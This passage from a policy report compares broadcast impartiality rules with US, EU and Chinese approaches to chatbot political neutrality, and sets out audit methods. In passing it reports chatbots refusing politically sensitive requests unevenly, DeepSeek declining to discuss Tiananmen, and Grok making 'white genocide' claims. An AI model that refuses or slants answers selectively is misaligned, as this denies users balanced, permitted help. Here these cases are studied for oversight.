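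On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review, finding that ABC was likely to prove that the FCC was retaliating against it for its speech. She counted eleven occasions in two years when Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences, and found that Disney had responded to every query in the discrimination inquiry. She also held that the threat of losing a licence could "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness" long before any decision. The FCC had made much the same argument against the fairness doctrine in 1985.

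The ruling is preliminary, and the FCC plans to appeal (Terence, 2026, *Disney scores a court victory over the FCC in 1st Amendment lawsuit*). AliKhan declined to forbid the FCC from threatening ABC over its programmes. Abolishing every rule about balance would not have prevented the review, because the FCC based it on employment discrimination, and an administration that controls licences can find grounds other than balance for using them.

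### Too lenient in Britain?

The main complaint in Britain is that the regulator does too little. Chris Banatvala, who wrote Ofcom's broadcasting code, told Byline Times in October 2026 that Ofcom had created a false distinction between news and current affairs. Mortimer reports that Banatvala thinks this lets highly partisan politicians present what are really news programmes on GB News. The channel's best-known politician-presenter is Nigel Farage, and it has about a dozen others. Barnett's November essay makes the same argument.

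Ofcom usually answers such criticism by saying that it must also respect freedom of expression, and it can point to its fine over the *People's Forum*. GB News thinks Ofcom has been too harsh. Its chief executive, Frangopoulos, called the fine a direct attack on free speech and journalism.

Leniency can be selective too, if a regulator overlooks in one channel what it would punish in another. Critics have good evidence that GB News programmes are partisan and that Ofcom seldom intervenes. To show favouritism, they would also need to show that Ofcom had treated a comparable left-wing channel more severely, but Britain has no comparable left-wing channel. The fine on RT is not a fair comparison because RT was an arm of a foreign state and had committed seven breaches.

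### What makes abuse easier

Vague terms give officials room to choose their targets. Colson found the networks nervous because they did not know what the law required, and the term "partisan purposes" makes producers similarly nervous about booking a candidate. But "due impartiality" is also vague, and Ofcom's critics mostly accuse it of weakness, so vagueness alone does not cause a regulator to be used for political ends.

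Discretion over whom to investigate matters more, because a regulator can apply the rule correctly in every case it takes up and still produce a biased result. This can happen whether it starts its own inquiries, and so chooses the cases itself, or waits for complaints, which leaves much of the choice to whoever is best organised. In 1964 that was the Democratic Party.

The most harmful condition is that a complaint penalises a broadcaster before any ruling. Stations in the 1960s dropped programmes to avoid the expense of complaints, and *The View* stopped inviting candidates while its case was pending. A government that only wants to stop the criticism does not need to win the case, and may be better off without a ruling that someone could appeal.

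American presidents choose the FCC's chair, and Henry, Burch and Carr each took up a concern of the president who chose them. Carr has gone further than most by accepting Trump's view that the FCC is not an independent agency, according to Ars Technica's *Trump FCC asks public to comment* (2026). The British government also appoints Ofcom's chair, but ministers do not decide individual programme complaints.

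### Which safeguards have worked?

Courts provide the best-documented protection. AliKhan stopped the licence review, and the High Court's 2025 ruling made Ofcom drop a reading of its rules that the judge found unlawful. But AliKhan's order came almost seven months after the FCC's demand and three weeks after the elections, too late for any candidate who had wanted to appear on *The View*. A court order also works only if the government obeys it. In October another judge ruled against the White House for shutting out CNN, MS NOW and Politico, but NPR reports that the White House still limits their access.

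Deference to a broadcaster's honest news judgement also helped. In the *Donahue* case, the FCC accepted that judgement unless it was unreasonable or made in bad faith (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2026). This test protected a Republican's appearance in 2006 and Democrats' appearances later. The talk-show dispute began when the FCC stopped assuming that the test applied. The drawback is that a show can favour one party for years and call every booking newsworthy.

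Advance rulings are less reliable than they look. The 2002 decision gave *The View* more than twenty years of certainty, but the FCC now describes it as a letter from a staff member. Such rulings would protect broadcasters better if a later commission could withdraw them only for future programmes, and only after giving notice and reasons.

A British case gives some support for independent appointments. In 2021 the government wanted Paul Dacre, a former editor of the *Daily Mail*, to chair Ofcom. An interview panel judged him unsuitable, ministers restarted the competition, and Dacre eventually withdrew. The panel made it harder to install a political ally, although the job then went to Michael Grade, a Conservative member of the House of Lords.

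Regulators could also require complainants to disclose who is paying them. The only evidence for this is that secrecy helped complainants in the 1960s, when stations did not know that the test-ban committee was a White House front. Disclosure would not have stopped the Democrats from complaining, but station owners and the Supreme Court would have known who was paying for the complaints. It would not stop a president from making demands in public, though in ABC's case such demands gave the judge much of her evidence.

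## What do governments now require of AI neutrality, and is it lawful?

No US federal law requires a private company's chatbot to give politically balanced answers. The federal government has set conditions for the AI it buys, and has proposed treating undisclosed ideological steering as consumer deception. The European Union makes the largest online services assess the risks they create.

### Conditions on what the government buys

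Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

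The second principle bars developers from *intentionally* building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. An official can therefore ask for a speech in favour of a carbon tax. A vendor can also sell a model with a built-in viewpoint if it discloses that viewpoint, for example by showing the agency the system prompt. The rule is thus partly a labelling requirement, but unlike Ofcom's rule for personal-view programmes, it does not require other views alongside the labelled one.

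All the order's examples of bias come from one political side. They include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people. The order also counts the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI. But research can partly answer whether lenders treat black and white applicants differently, so a model that follows the evidence, as the first principle requires, might have to use a concept the order lists as a distortion.

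The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal purchasing, turned the order into instructions in December 2025. The memorandum, numbered M-26-04, is by its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every LLM vendor for:

- a policy on acceptable uses;
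- a summary of the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests, including paired-prompt tests. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any other government, which would include an American state. Contracts must make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so the agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays for removing the system. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

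### One department's contract clause

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) followed on 8 May, with a clause for contracts in which AI is a main part of the purchase. For now, it excludes the contracts under which outside organisations manage the department's sites, because officials had not worked out how to apply the policy to research.

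The clause is stricter than the order, which forbids intentional bias. The clause requires that the model's default responses "do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", intentionally or not. Vendors must test for systematic bias, recheck compliance every year, and give advance notice of changes likely to affect neutrality. If the department finds a material violation, the vendor gets time to fix it at its own expense. After that, the department can withhold payment, switch off functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance history, or end the contract.

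Judging a model by its default responses makes sense because an agency can test those but can't easily test a developer's intentions. But the clause has no equivalent of the word "due" in the British rule. Its literal wording forbids a default response that disadvantages *any* viewpoint, and a truthful answer about vaccines disadvantages the view that they cause autism. The clause also requires factual accuracy, which presumably takes priority in such a case, but that priority isn't written down. A nervous vendor could comply literally by giving false balance.

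Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the aim of unbiased government AI but doubts that the memorandum will achieve it. Vendors supply their own test results, and user complaints can go to the vendor without reaching the government. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the large developers already had contracts, some of them nearly free. xAI, for example, agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency, so it would lose very little if the government withheld payment and much more if it lost access to government users.

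Hickok also reports that a coalition including her own organisation had told OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its "white genocide" claims and its apparent scepticism about the Holocaust death toll. As of March 2026, the administration was still expanding Grok's use, including on a military platform open to more than three million people. This could be selective enforcement, since the order's complaints are all about left-wing bias and Grok's reported failures were of a different kind, or it could be lax enforcement in general. Outsiders can't tell which without published test results for Grok and its competitors.

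### Steering as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business conduct. In July 2026 it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement that would apply this ban to ideological steering of AI (FTC 2026). The statement would cover products sold to the public, so it would reach much further than the purchasing rules.

According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, the reasoning is that companies sell AI as a tool for solving problems, which implies that it gives the best answers the technology allows. Consumers trust it, and one developer found that they accepted its answers without checking more than 90 per cent of the time. They therefore expect accuracy unless told otherwise. A company that deliberately steers answers towards a different goal without disclosing it is probably deceiving them, but one that makes an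 honest mistake is not. A company can avoid liability by disclosing clearly and prominently what the system puts first, though boilerplate is unlikely to be enough.

The 90 per cent figure only weakly supports this. It is some evidence that people trust the answers, but not that they believe nobody has shaped them.

The FTC's main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which targeted "algorithmic discrimination". The FTC says the law pressures companies to alter accurate output to avoid worse results for some groups, and that federal law overrides it to the extent that it requires deception. This example was already out of date. The FTC's summary, reposted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), calls the Act "recently revised", and Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets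 state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed its original rules.

It is also a poor example of political steering, because the law was mainly about decisions such as whom to hire. Suppose a company that rarely hired women trains a hiring tool on its past choices. The tool may accurately predict whom the company would have picked but not who would do the job well. Correcting the tool's bias could make its predictions of job performance more accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accordingly rejects the claim that removing bias makes a system less accurate or deceives anyone.

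Free-market groups objected as well. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, agree with the FTC that conflicting state laws seriously burden developers. But they distinguish a state forcing an ideology on a company from a company choosing its own. To enforce the policy, officials would have to compare a model's stated values with its answers and decide whether they match closely enough. Purnell and Thierer point out that nobody expects a video game to announce its politics before sale. They also expect later administrations to use the power against views those administrations dislike.

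Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, three digital-rights groups, made the most detailed case against the FTC's proposal in their joint comment, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). They argue that a single claim can be accurate or inaccurate, but a language model as a whole can't be, any more than a search engine can. They add that there is no unsteered version of a model to return to, because a model is barely usable after its first round of training and every later step involves someone's choice about which answers are better. The groups also note that the FTC offers no survey of what consumers expect, and that its footnotes show companies making different promises. xAI advertises Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered", while Anthropic advertises Claude as "safe, accurate,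 and secure".

The FTC has a stronger case when a company breaks a specific promise. If a developer advertised its chatbot as politically neutral while its system prompt told the model to favour one party, customers would have a legitimate grievance, and officials could prove it by comparing the advertisement with the prompt. The three groups accept that the FTC may pursue false claims about AI products, as it did with a company that exaggerated what its "robot lawyer" could do. The proposal goes further by treating general advertising about usefulness as a promise of ideological purity.

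The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for comment until 31 July. Digital Policy Alert's regulatory tracker, *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), then listed the FTC as processing the responses, and there was no sign of a final version by the end of August. Even a final statement would not have the force of law, so the FTC would still have to persuade a court in an actual case. A developer might still change its model to avoid such a case.

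### Would the First Amendment allow a neutrality rule?

If Congress went further and ordered every chatbot to give balanced answers on contested matters, a court would have to decide whether those answers are protected speech. The three digital-rights groups think they are, because developers choose what a model learns and how it should respond. They cite the Supreme Court's 2011 decision that video games are protected even though what appears on screen depends on the player. They also argue that users have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it.

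Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that it was. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output. The question is difficult because nobody at the company wrote or read the particular answers.

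This creates a problem for both American measures, because they target deliberate slant. A developer that deliberately trains its model to argue for a carbon tax makes something very like an editorial choice, and so has the best claim to protection. A lean that a model unintentionally picks up from its training text expresses nobody's view and has a weaker claim, but neither the order nor the FTC's proposal covers it.

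If the answers are protected, the government needs a justification for regulating them, and the one it used for broadcasting does not apply. *Red Lion* rested on the scarcity of frequencies, whereas one company's chatbot does not stop another from operating. Only a few companies have the money and computing power to train a leading model, but the Supreme Court heard a similar argument about newspaper monopolies in *Tornillo* and still struck down Florida's right of reply. In 1997 it also declined to extend the broadcasting rules to the internet.

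The most relevant recent decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts, arguing that the platforms were silencing conservatives. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority also explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. It also said that Texas could not interfere with Facebook's main feed simply to get a better mix of views, because the government may not "un-bias" private speech it considers biased. A law requiring balanced chatbot answers would have the same purpose.

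*Moody* leaves some room for argument because the majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and follow no standards of the platform's own. A chatbot that agrees with every user looks a little like such a feed, since it has no consistent position for the First Amendment to protect. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing separately, questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI model decide what is hateful. Three other justices said that the majority's discussion of the platforms' feeds was not binding.

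There is also a more general case for regulation. *Red Lion* put the audience's interests first, and chatbot users are in some ways more exposed than a broadcaster's audience because the answers they get are private. *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as more Americans get their information through them. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and it usually lets the government require plain factual disclosures about a product.

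These points justify telling users more, but they don't justify a duty of balance. The three groups think a requirement to publish system prompts might survive in court, because the text already exists and the company would not have to characterise its own beliefs. The FTC's version would make a company announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy, which most companies would regard as false. A general duty of balance would probably fail under *Moody*.

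### Why a customer can ask for more

The government has much more freedom when it buys a chatbot. An agency that wants a chatbot to answer questions about pensions can require that it not discuss abortion, just as the agency can tell a contractor what to print in a leaflet. Even the three groups, who oppose nearly everything in the FTC's proposal, say the purchasing order "may well be permissible".

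This freedom has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could decide what a grant paid for, but could not make recipients adopt its views as their own. By the same logic, an agency could demand a neutral model for its staff but could not require the vendor to change the chatbot it sells to everyone else. Contractors also have some protection against losing government work because of their political speech. If officials ended contracts only with companies whose public statements annoyed the president, the clause's neutral wording would not make those terminations lawful.

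A vendor can supply a separate government version, but if maintaining two versions costs too much, it may give all its customers the one that meets federal requirements. The Energy Department's clause also binds subcontractors at every level, so it can affect companies that never dealt with the government directly.

### Voting advice and risk assessments in Europe

In October 2025, eight days before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice. It had given four chatbots the views of imaginary voters and asked which party suited each voter. In 56 per cent of cases, the first choice was the nationalist PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks–PvdA. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80 per cent. Some parties, such as the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even when the voter's views matched theirs.

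The two parties the chatbots favoured are on opposite sides of Dutch politics, so a test that averaged the answers on a left-right scale might have found little bias, even though the chatbots were giving many people bad advice. A two-sided paired-prompt test, designed with American politics in mind, could easily miss this.

But the warning is open to criticism. Naming one party out of more than a dozen is harder than describing what each party proposes, so a chatbot that does the first badly may still do the second without bias. The authority also urged developers to stop their chatbots from being used for voting advice. The safest way to comply would be to refuse all election questions, including those that chatbots answer well. Since this was only a warning, developers could still choose a narrower solution.

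The European Commission has stronger powers over ChatGPT, which it designated in August 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. The law's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Operators must assess each year whether their services create serious risks, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company of its decision.

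None of this requires a balanced answer to any particular question. OpenAI might have to examine whether ChatGPT gives wrong polling dates, or whether its memory of past conversations tilts answers towards a user's own party. But a user who got a one-sided answer about immigration could not win a ruling that it broke a duty of impartiality, as a viewer can by complaining to Ofcom about a programme. The approach suits a system that gives millions of private answers, because the company has to look for patterns that no single user could notice. Its weaknesses are that the company is the first to judge its own risks, and that a regulator could interpret "negative effects" on public debate too broadly. Purnell and Thierer accuse European officials of overzealous speech policing, and think the FTC's proposal would make it hard for Americans to keep complaining about that policing.

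### What happens when a state sets the terms

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". The same article requires providers to make their output more accurate and reliable. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular abroad in early 2025, it refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. A rule can evidently require both accuracy and political obedience, and when the two conflict, a developer will obey the part that officials enforce.

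Research published in July 2026 found that language models reflect states' restrictions on speech. This can happen without any order to the developer, because a model trained on censored text learns from what the censors left in. The American purchasing rules are much milder than China's. They apply only to what the government buys, they allow a vendor to comply by disclosing its model's viewpoint, and a company can challenge them in court. But they share the most important feature here, which is that officials decide whether an answer is acceptably neutral.

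M-26-04 lets agencies ask vendors how they have altered a model to satisfy other governments, but it does not require anyone to tell the public about changes vendors have made to satisfy the United States.

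## Which broadcast mechanisms would work for a chatbot?

Most broadcast mechanisms would need changes to work for a chatbot, and a few would not work at all, because a chatbot's answers have no shared recording and are not part of a schedule.

### Private answers and repeatable questions

A chatbot's user chooses the question and often builds an opinion into it, as in "Why do politicians let landlords rob us?" The chatbot may also draw on earlier conversations, so two people who type the same question can get different answers. Even one person who repeats a question will usually get new wording, because models generate text partly at random. The developer may therefore be unable to reproduce the answer in a complainant's screenshot.

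The number of answers is another problem. ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025. If 1 per cent of the answers touched on politics and a reader needed a minute for each, a complaints body would need more than 50,000 full-time readers to read them all.

But anyone can rerun a chatbot conversation with the parties swapped to check whether the chatbot is equally tough on both, which nobody can do with a television interview. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test of this kind. The board is an independent body that Meta created and funded to review its content decisions. In March 2026 the board gave ten models seven kinds of political request about leaders and institutions in ten places, repeated each prompt five times, and collected 13,524 responses. When asked for a protest flyer or a satirical poem, the models refused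 14 per cent of requests about places that tolerate criticism of their leaders, such as Japan and Britain, and 34 per cent of requests about places that punish it, such as China and Thailand.

A user who failed to get a flyer about Xi Jinping would have no reason to suspect that the same model would write one about Charles III. The board could not determine why the responses differed. It ran its tests in English on the underlying models, not the consumer apps, so it learned nothing about the effect of memory.

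Testers can also remove a single clue, such as the party's name. *Polistemics* (2026) examined how models pass on political material with and without it. The models toned down the language of Germany's right-wing AfD more than that of other parties. But the AfD's results improved most when the names were removed, so the models were apparently reacting partly to who was speaking.

### What the answer should contain

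The British "due" test lets the required balance vary with the subject, the format and what the audience expects. Chatbots need this flexibility more than broadcasters do, because the same chatbot explains how rent control works, discusses whether a city should adopt it, and writes speeches for either side. But audience expectation would have to mean what the user asked for, not what the chatbot inferred about the user's politics. Otherwise a developer could justify giving conservatives only conservative answers, much as a partisan channel might argue that its viewers expect partisanship.

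For a chatbot, balance over linked programmes works only within a conversation. If a user asks for the case for a policy and then for the case against it, the second answer balances the first. But the user may never ask the second question, so the first answer to an open question has to include the other side.

A right of reply is much harder to adapt. The American personal attack rule let the target of an attack reply to roughly the same audience. The target of a chatbot's attack will probably never hear of it, and can't reach the people who read it. Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025), in *From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"*, point out that a platform can take down a post, but a developer has to prevent or redirect an answer as the model generates it. A right to correction would be a workable substitute. Someone who showed that a chatbot was making false claims about them could require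 the developer to fix the problem and check that the fix held when users reworded the question. This right would be narrower than the old rule, which applied whether or not the attack was true.

Signalling transfers easily to chatbots. A broadcaster can announce that a programme is a personal view, and a chatbot can likewise label an essay as one-sided. Labels would also suit products with a built-in viewpoint, such as a party's campaign chatbot. But a developer can't label a slant it hasn't noticed.

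### How to find and judge one-sided answers

Complaints alert broadcast regulators to cases they would otherwise miss. But a chatbot user can't know what answer someone with opposing politics would have got, so a complaint would be more useful as a reason to run tests than as a case to rule on. With the user's permission, a tester could ask the chatbot the same question and its equivalent from the other political side a few hundred times each, then judge the pattern of answers. The number of complaints would then matter little, so organised campaigns would lose much of their advantage.

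LLMs could do some of the reading needed to monitor a chatbot. RadioToday's *Ofcom to test AI on broadcast news* reports that Ofcom plans a pilot in which LLMs help to analyse news content at scale. But the regulator would then be relying on another model's standard of neutrality, and the four models that Vlahos and colleagues used as judges gave widely different results.

Producers can learn from Ofcom's published decisions how it is likely to treat similar programmes. Developers could learn the same from decisions about chatbots if these included the prompts, a sample of the answers, the model's version and the reasons for the decision. A ruling that a chatbot had wrongly presented a settled fact as open would still be useful to developers after that model was no longer in use. The regulator would have to keep some other prompts secret, as Forum AI does with its test questions.

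Thematic reviews, such as those the BBC commissioned on economics and migration, probably transfer best. They examine a large body of output for patterns that no single user can see. The Oversight Board's study is already close to a thematic review. The Dutch data protection authority added a benchmark from outside the AI industry by comparing four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online voting aids (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). Reviewers would still need subject experts, because a mirror-image test can't detect an assumption that both answers share, such as the comparison of government debt to a household's.

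### Presenters, owners and licences

Ofcom restricts the use of politicians as newsreaders because they have a stake in the news. A chatbot has no newsreader, but the people who write its instructions have the most similar influence. The closest British precedent for restricting them is the ban on a licensee airing its own opinions on policy. An equivalent rule for chatbots would stop a company's owner from writing personal political views into the system prompt of a product sold as neutral. An American law imposing this rule would face First Amendment objections, but a company could adopt the rule itself, and a customer could put it in a contract.

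Licence sanctions wouldn't work for chatbots, because developers don't need a licence to offer one. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it meets the Act's definition of a regulated service or is part of one. The duties Ofcom describes concern illegal content and the protection of children, not political balance.

Creating a licence for this purpose would also be a mistake. Samples and Matzko describe how American regulators closed Bob Shuler's radio station in the early 1930s, when his own broadcasts took up only three hours of its week. The station gave another 20 hours, mostly free of charge, to groups such as the Boy Scouts and a music conservatory, and they lost their airtime too. Shutting down a chatbot over its political answers would also take it away from everyone who uses it for homework or computer code.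 The lawyer who conducted the case against Shuler was a former city prosecutor whom Shuler had forced to resign, which suggests that people with a personal grudge might use such a power.

| Mechanism | Purpose in broadcasting | Does it transfer? | Form for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Due" test | Fits the standard to the subject and programme | Yes | Fit it to the subject and the request, not to the user's inferred politics |
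| Linked programmes | Let one programme balance another | Partly | Balance within a conversation, never across users |
| Right of reply | Lets the target of an attack answer it | Barely | Correct false claims and retest |
| Signalling of opinion | Tells the audience that a view is partial | Yes | Label one-sided answers and partisan products |
| Complaints | Bring cases to the regulator | Partly | Use them as leads for repeated tests |
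| Reasoned decisions | Make rulings predictable | Yes | Publish prompts, answers, model version and reasons |
| Thematic reviews | Find patterns across output | Yes, and testers can do more | Combine mirror-image tests with subject experts |
| Limits on partisan presenters | Keep interested parties from delivering the news | Partly | Restrict or disclose political instructions |
| Licence sanctions | Punish serious breaches | No | Use contract remedies and penalties for false promises |

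### A conversation about rent control

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether rent control is good policy. Part of the question is factual. In a 2012 poll of leading American economists, 81 per cent disagreed that limits on rent increases had improved the amount and quality of affordable housing in cities such as New York, and 2 per cent agreed. Research on San Francisco by Rebecca Diamond and colleagues found that rent control helped tenants stay in their homes, but that landlords covered by it cut their supply of rental housing by 15 per cent. Whether helping those tenants justifies the loss of rental housing is a question of values.

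The equal-time rule does not itself apply here, because it covers only candidates. It would apply if the chatbot quoted a mayoral candidate who supported rent control, and her rivals could then claim comparable space. A developer that borrowed the idea of equal shares might have the chatbot write 100 words for rent control and 100 against, which would hide how lopsided expert opinion is about its effect on housing supply. Equal shares would work even less well for the follow-up, where every paragraph in favour would need a matching paragraph against, although the user had asked for only one side.

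Under the fairness doctrine, the chatbot could not avoid important local issues altogether, and it would have to give opposing views a reasonable opportunity somewhere in its output. It could answer the first question by arguing against rent control, as long as it made the case for rent control elsewhere. This user would get the other side in the follow-up answer. But the chatbot could still comply if someone stopped after the first question and read only the case against.

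A duly impartial answer to the first question might read:

> Rent control helps tenants in controlled homes stay there. Most economists think it also reduces the supply of rental homes, which makes things harder for people still looking. Supporters think security for existing tenants justifies this, especially where building is slow. Opponents would rather build more homes or give poorer tenants money. Some cities compromise by exempting new buildings.

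This gives the economists' view due weight without letting economists settle the question of values, and it includes a position between the two sides. If the city were about to vote on rent control, the chatbot should cover more of the significant views. In the follow-up, it could argue wholeheartedly for one side, as a personal-view programme can. It might write that a family forced to move loses its school and neighbours, that tenants can't wait ten years for new homes, and that a well-designed cap exempts new buildings. It should label this as one side's case, but it need only mention the objections briefly because the user has just read them.

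Under maximum equal approval, the wording would depend on how supporters and opponents of rent control rate the possible answers. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposed an earlier version of the idea, which was to ask people on each side whether an answer "fairly includes their perspective". The winner would probably resemble the short balanced answers that won on most issues in the later study. It might mention the economists' poll, depending on how both groups reacted.

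The definition doesn't suit the follow-up, because opponents would probably give a forceful case for rent control a low score. A developer seeking equal approval would have to weaken the case until it no longer met the request. A better measure would be whether the chatbot argues equally well for the other side when asked, which a paired-prompt test measures.

### How many prompts does an audit need?

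Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot refuses requests from one political side more often than mirror-image requests from the other. Its true refusal rates are 5 per cent and 7 per cent. In a small test, chance could easily hide that gap or produce a similar one where none exists. A standard formula gives the number of prompts needed on each side:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

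Here *p*₁ is 0.05 and *p*₂ is 0.07. Using 1.96 limits the risk of finding a gap that doesn't exist to 5 per cent, and using 0.84 gives the auditor an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.1126 ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,200 prompts per side.

A tester can put 4,400 questions to a chatbot in a day, which no regulator could do with a television presenter. The number of questions needed depends heavily on the size of the gap. Distinguishing 5 per cent from 10 takes about 430 questions per side, while distinguishing it from 6 takes about 8,200. By the same formula, a test with 1,350 pairs, the number in Anthropic's evaluation, would miss a gap between 5 and 7 per cent about four times in ten.

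The formula also assumes that every prompt is different. Running 440 prompts five times each gives less information than running 2,200 different prompts, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. The auditor might then need two or three times as many answers.

A chatbot can pass a test like this and still treat people unfairly. For example, it might refuse 12 per cent of left-wing requests about guns and 2 per cent of right-wing ones, and do the reverse on immigration. With equal numbers of requests on both subjects, it would refuse 7 per cent from each side overall. Stray and colleagues found a similar pattern in Grok, whose approval scores were nearly even on average, although its answers leaned liberal on abortion and affirmative action and conservative on deportation and taxing the wealthy. The lopsided Dutch voting advice would also have looked fairly even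 on average, since the far-right PVV came first in 30 per cent of cases and the green-left alliance in 25 per cent, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

Auditors can report each issue separately, but they need more prompts to do so reliably. If they spread 2,200 prompts per side over 20 issues, each side gets 110 prompts per issue, which is enough to distinguish a rate of 5 per cent from one of about 17 per cent, but not from one of 7 per cent. Rare failures also barely change an average. If one answer in 500 is badly one-sided, a chatbot that gives a million political answers a day will produce 2,000 bad ones daily. Auditors should therefore also use angrily worded prompts and long conversations to look for the worst answers, and publish those answers with the average.

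### What reformers propose

In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan proposes "assistant neutrality", which does not mean political balance. Under the proposal, users could easily change which assistant answers when they press a button on their phone, assistants would show their sources, rival companies could buy access to search indexes on fair terms, and an overseer would publish figures such as the share of answers that cite sources. These rules would be hard to abuse because no official would have to judge political content. But a chatbot could cite a source for every sentence and still take all its sources from one side. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* describes a study by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, in which ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC when answering news questions. The share of answers that cite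 sources would not reveal that omission.

In *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) define communication bias as systematically favouring certain social, cultural or political perspectives, which can happen even when an answer contains nothing false. They argue that European law deals with this bias mostly as a by-product of rules about other harms. They want outside auditors to examine models, and authorities to investigate users' complaints and order changes to a product's design.

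The case for outside audits is strong, because developers still do much of the testing of their own models. The power to order changes is riskier, because an official who disliked a chatbot's answers on immigration could call them biased and demand a different model. Kuenzler and Schmid themselves warn that governments might use content rules to promote political agendas. Auditors who could only publish their findings would be less dangerous, though a developer could ignore them.

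Disclosing political instructions would help because outsiders can hardly discover them now. Asare-Kyei (2026), in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*, reports that the Oversight Board, of which she is a member, sent information requests to 16 government agencies in five countries, asking among other things whether they had tried to influence what AI models produce. No agency supplied the information. Many replied that they had none, and London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding most of it. The replies show that the public can't check for secret instructions, but not that such instructions are common. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, regards the refusals that the board measured as a real problem, but considers the FTC's fear of secret steering by companies speculative.

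The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has influenced an answer. Companies would have to base that notice on their own records rather than the model's explanation, because in the board's tests some models cited a policy against criticising named leaders and then criticised Donald Trump on request. The notice would still miss any slant that a model had learned from censored text.

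Another option is external pluralism, in which people choose among openly different chatbots. Kuenzler and Schmid favour more competition and more user control over how models work. Officials would then not have to define neutrality, but this approach helps only if the models differ and users know how they differ. At present, most leading models lean left. Even Grok is hard to place. Vlahos and colleagues cite some evaluations in which it leaned left like most models, and another in which it was the only one of eight models to lean right.

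People might also choose a chatbot that agrees with them and never consult another. Stray and colleagues prefer a source that both sides trust to rival sources that each have one side's trust, though they see a place for AI designed for advocacy. A mixture seems best. A campaign group should be free to offer a chatbot that argues its case, if it labels the chatbot clearly. But the maker of a general assistant should not rely on RT's argument that people can find the other side elsewhere.

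### Is broadcasting the wrong comparison?

One could accept all these adjustments and still think broadcasting is a misleading model. A broadcaster addresses a whole country, and its audience can't answer back. A chatbot user picks the subject, can easily ask for the other side, and may be using the chatbot to draft their own writing. On this view, a chatbot is more like a librarian or a word processor than a television channel, and a duty of impartiality would regulate what people read and write in private. Samples and Matzko add that a public-interest standard inevitably gives officials leverage over political speech.

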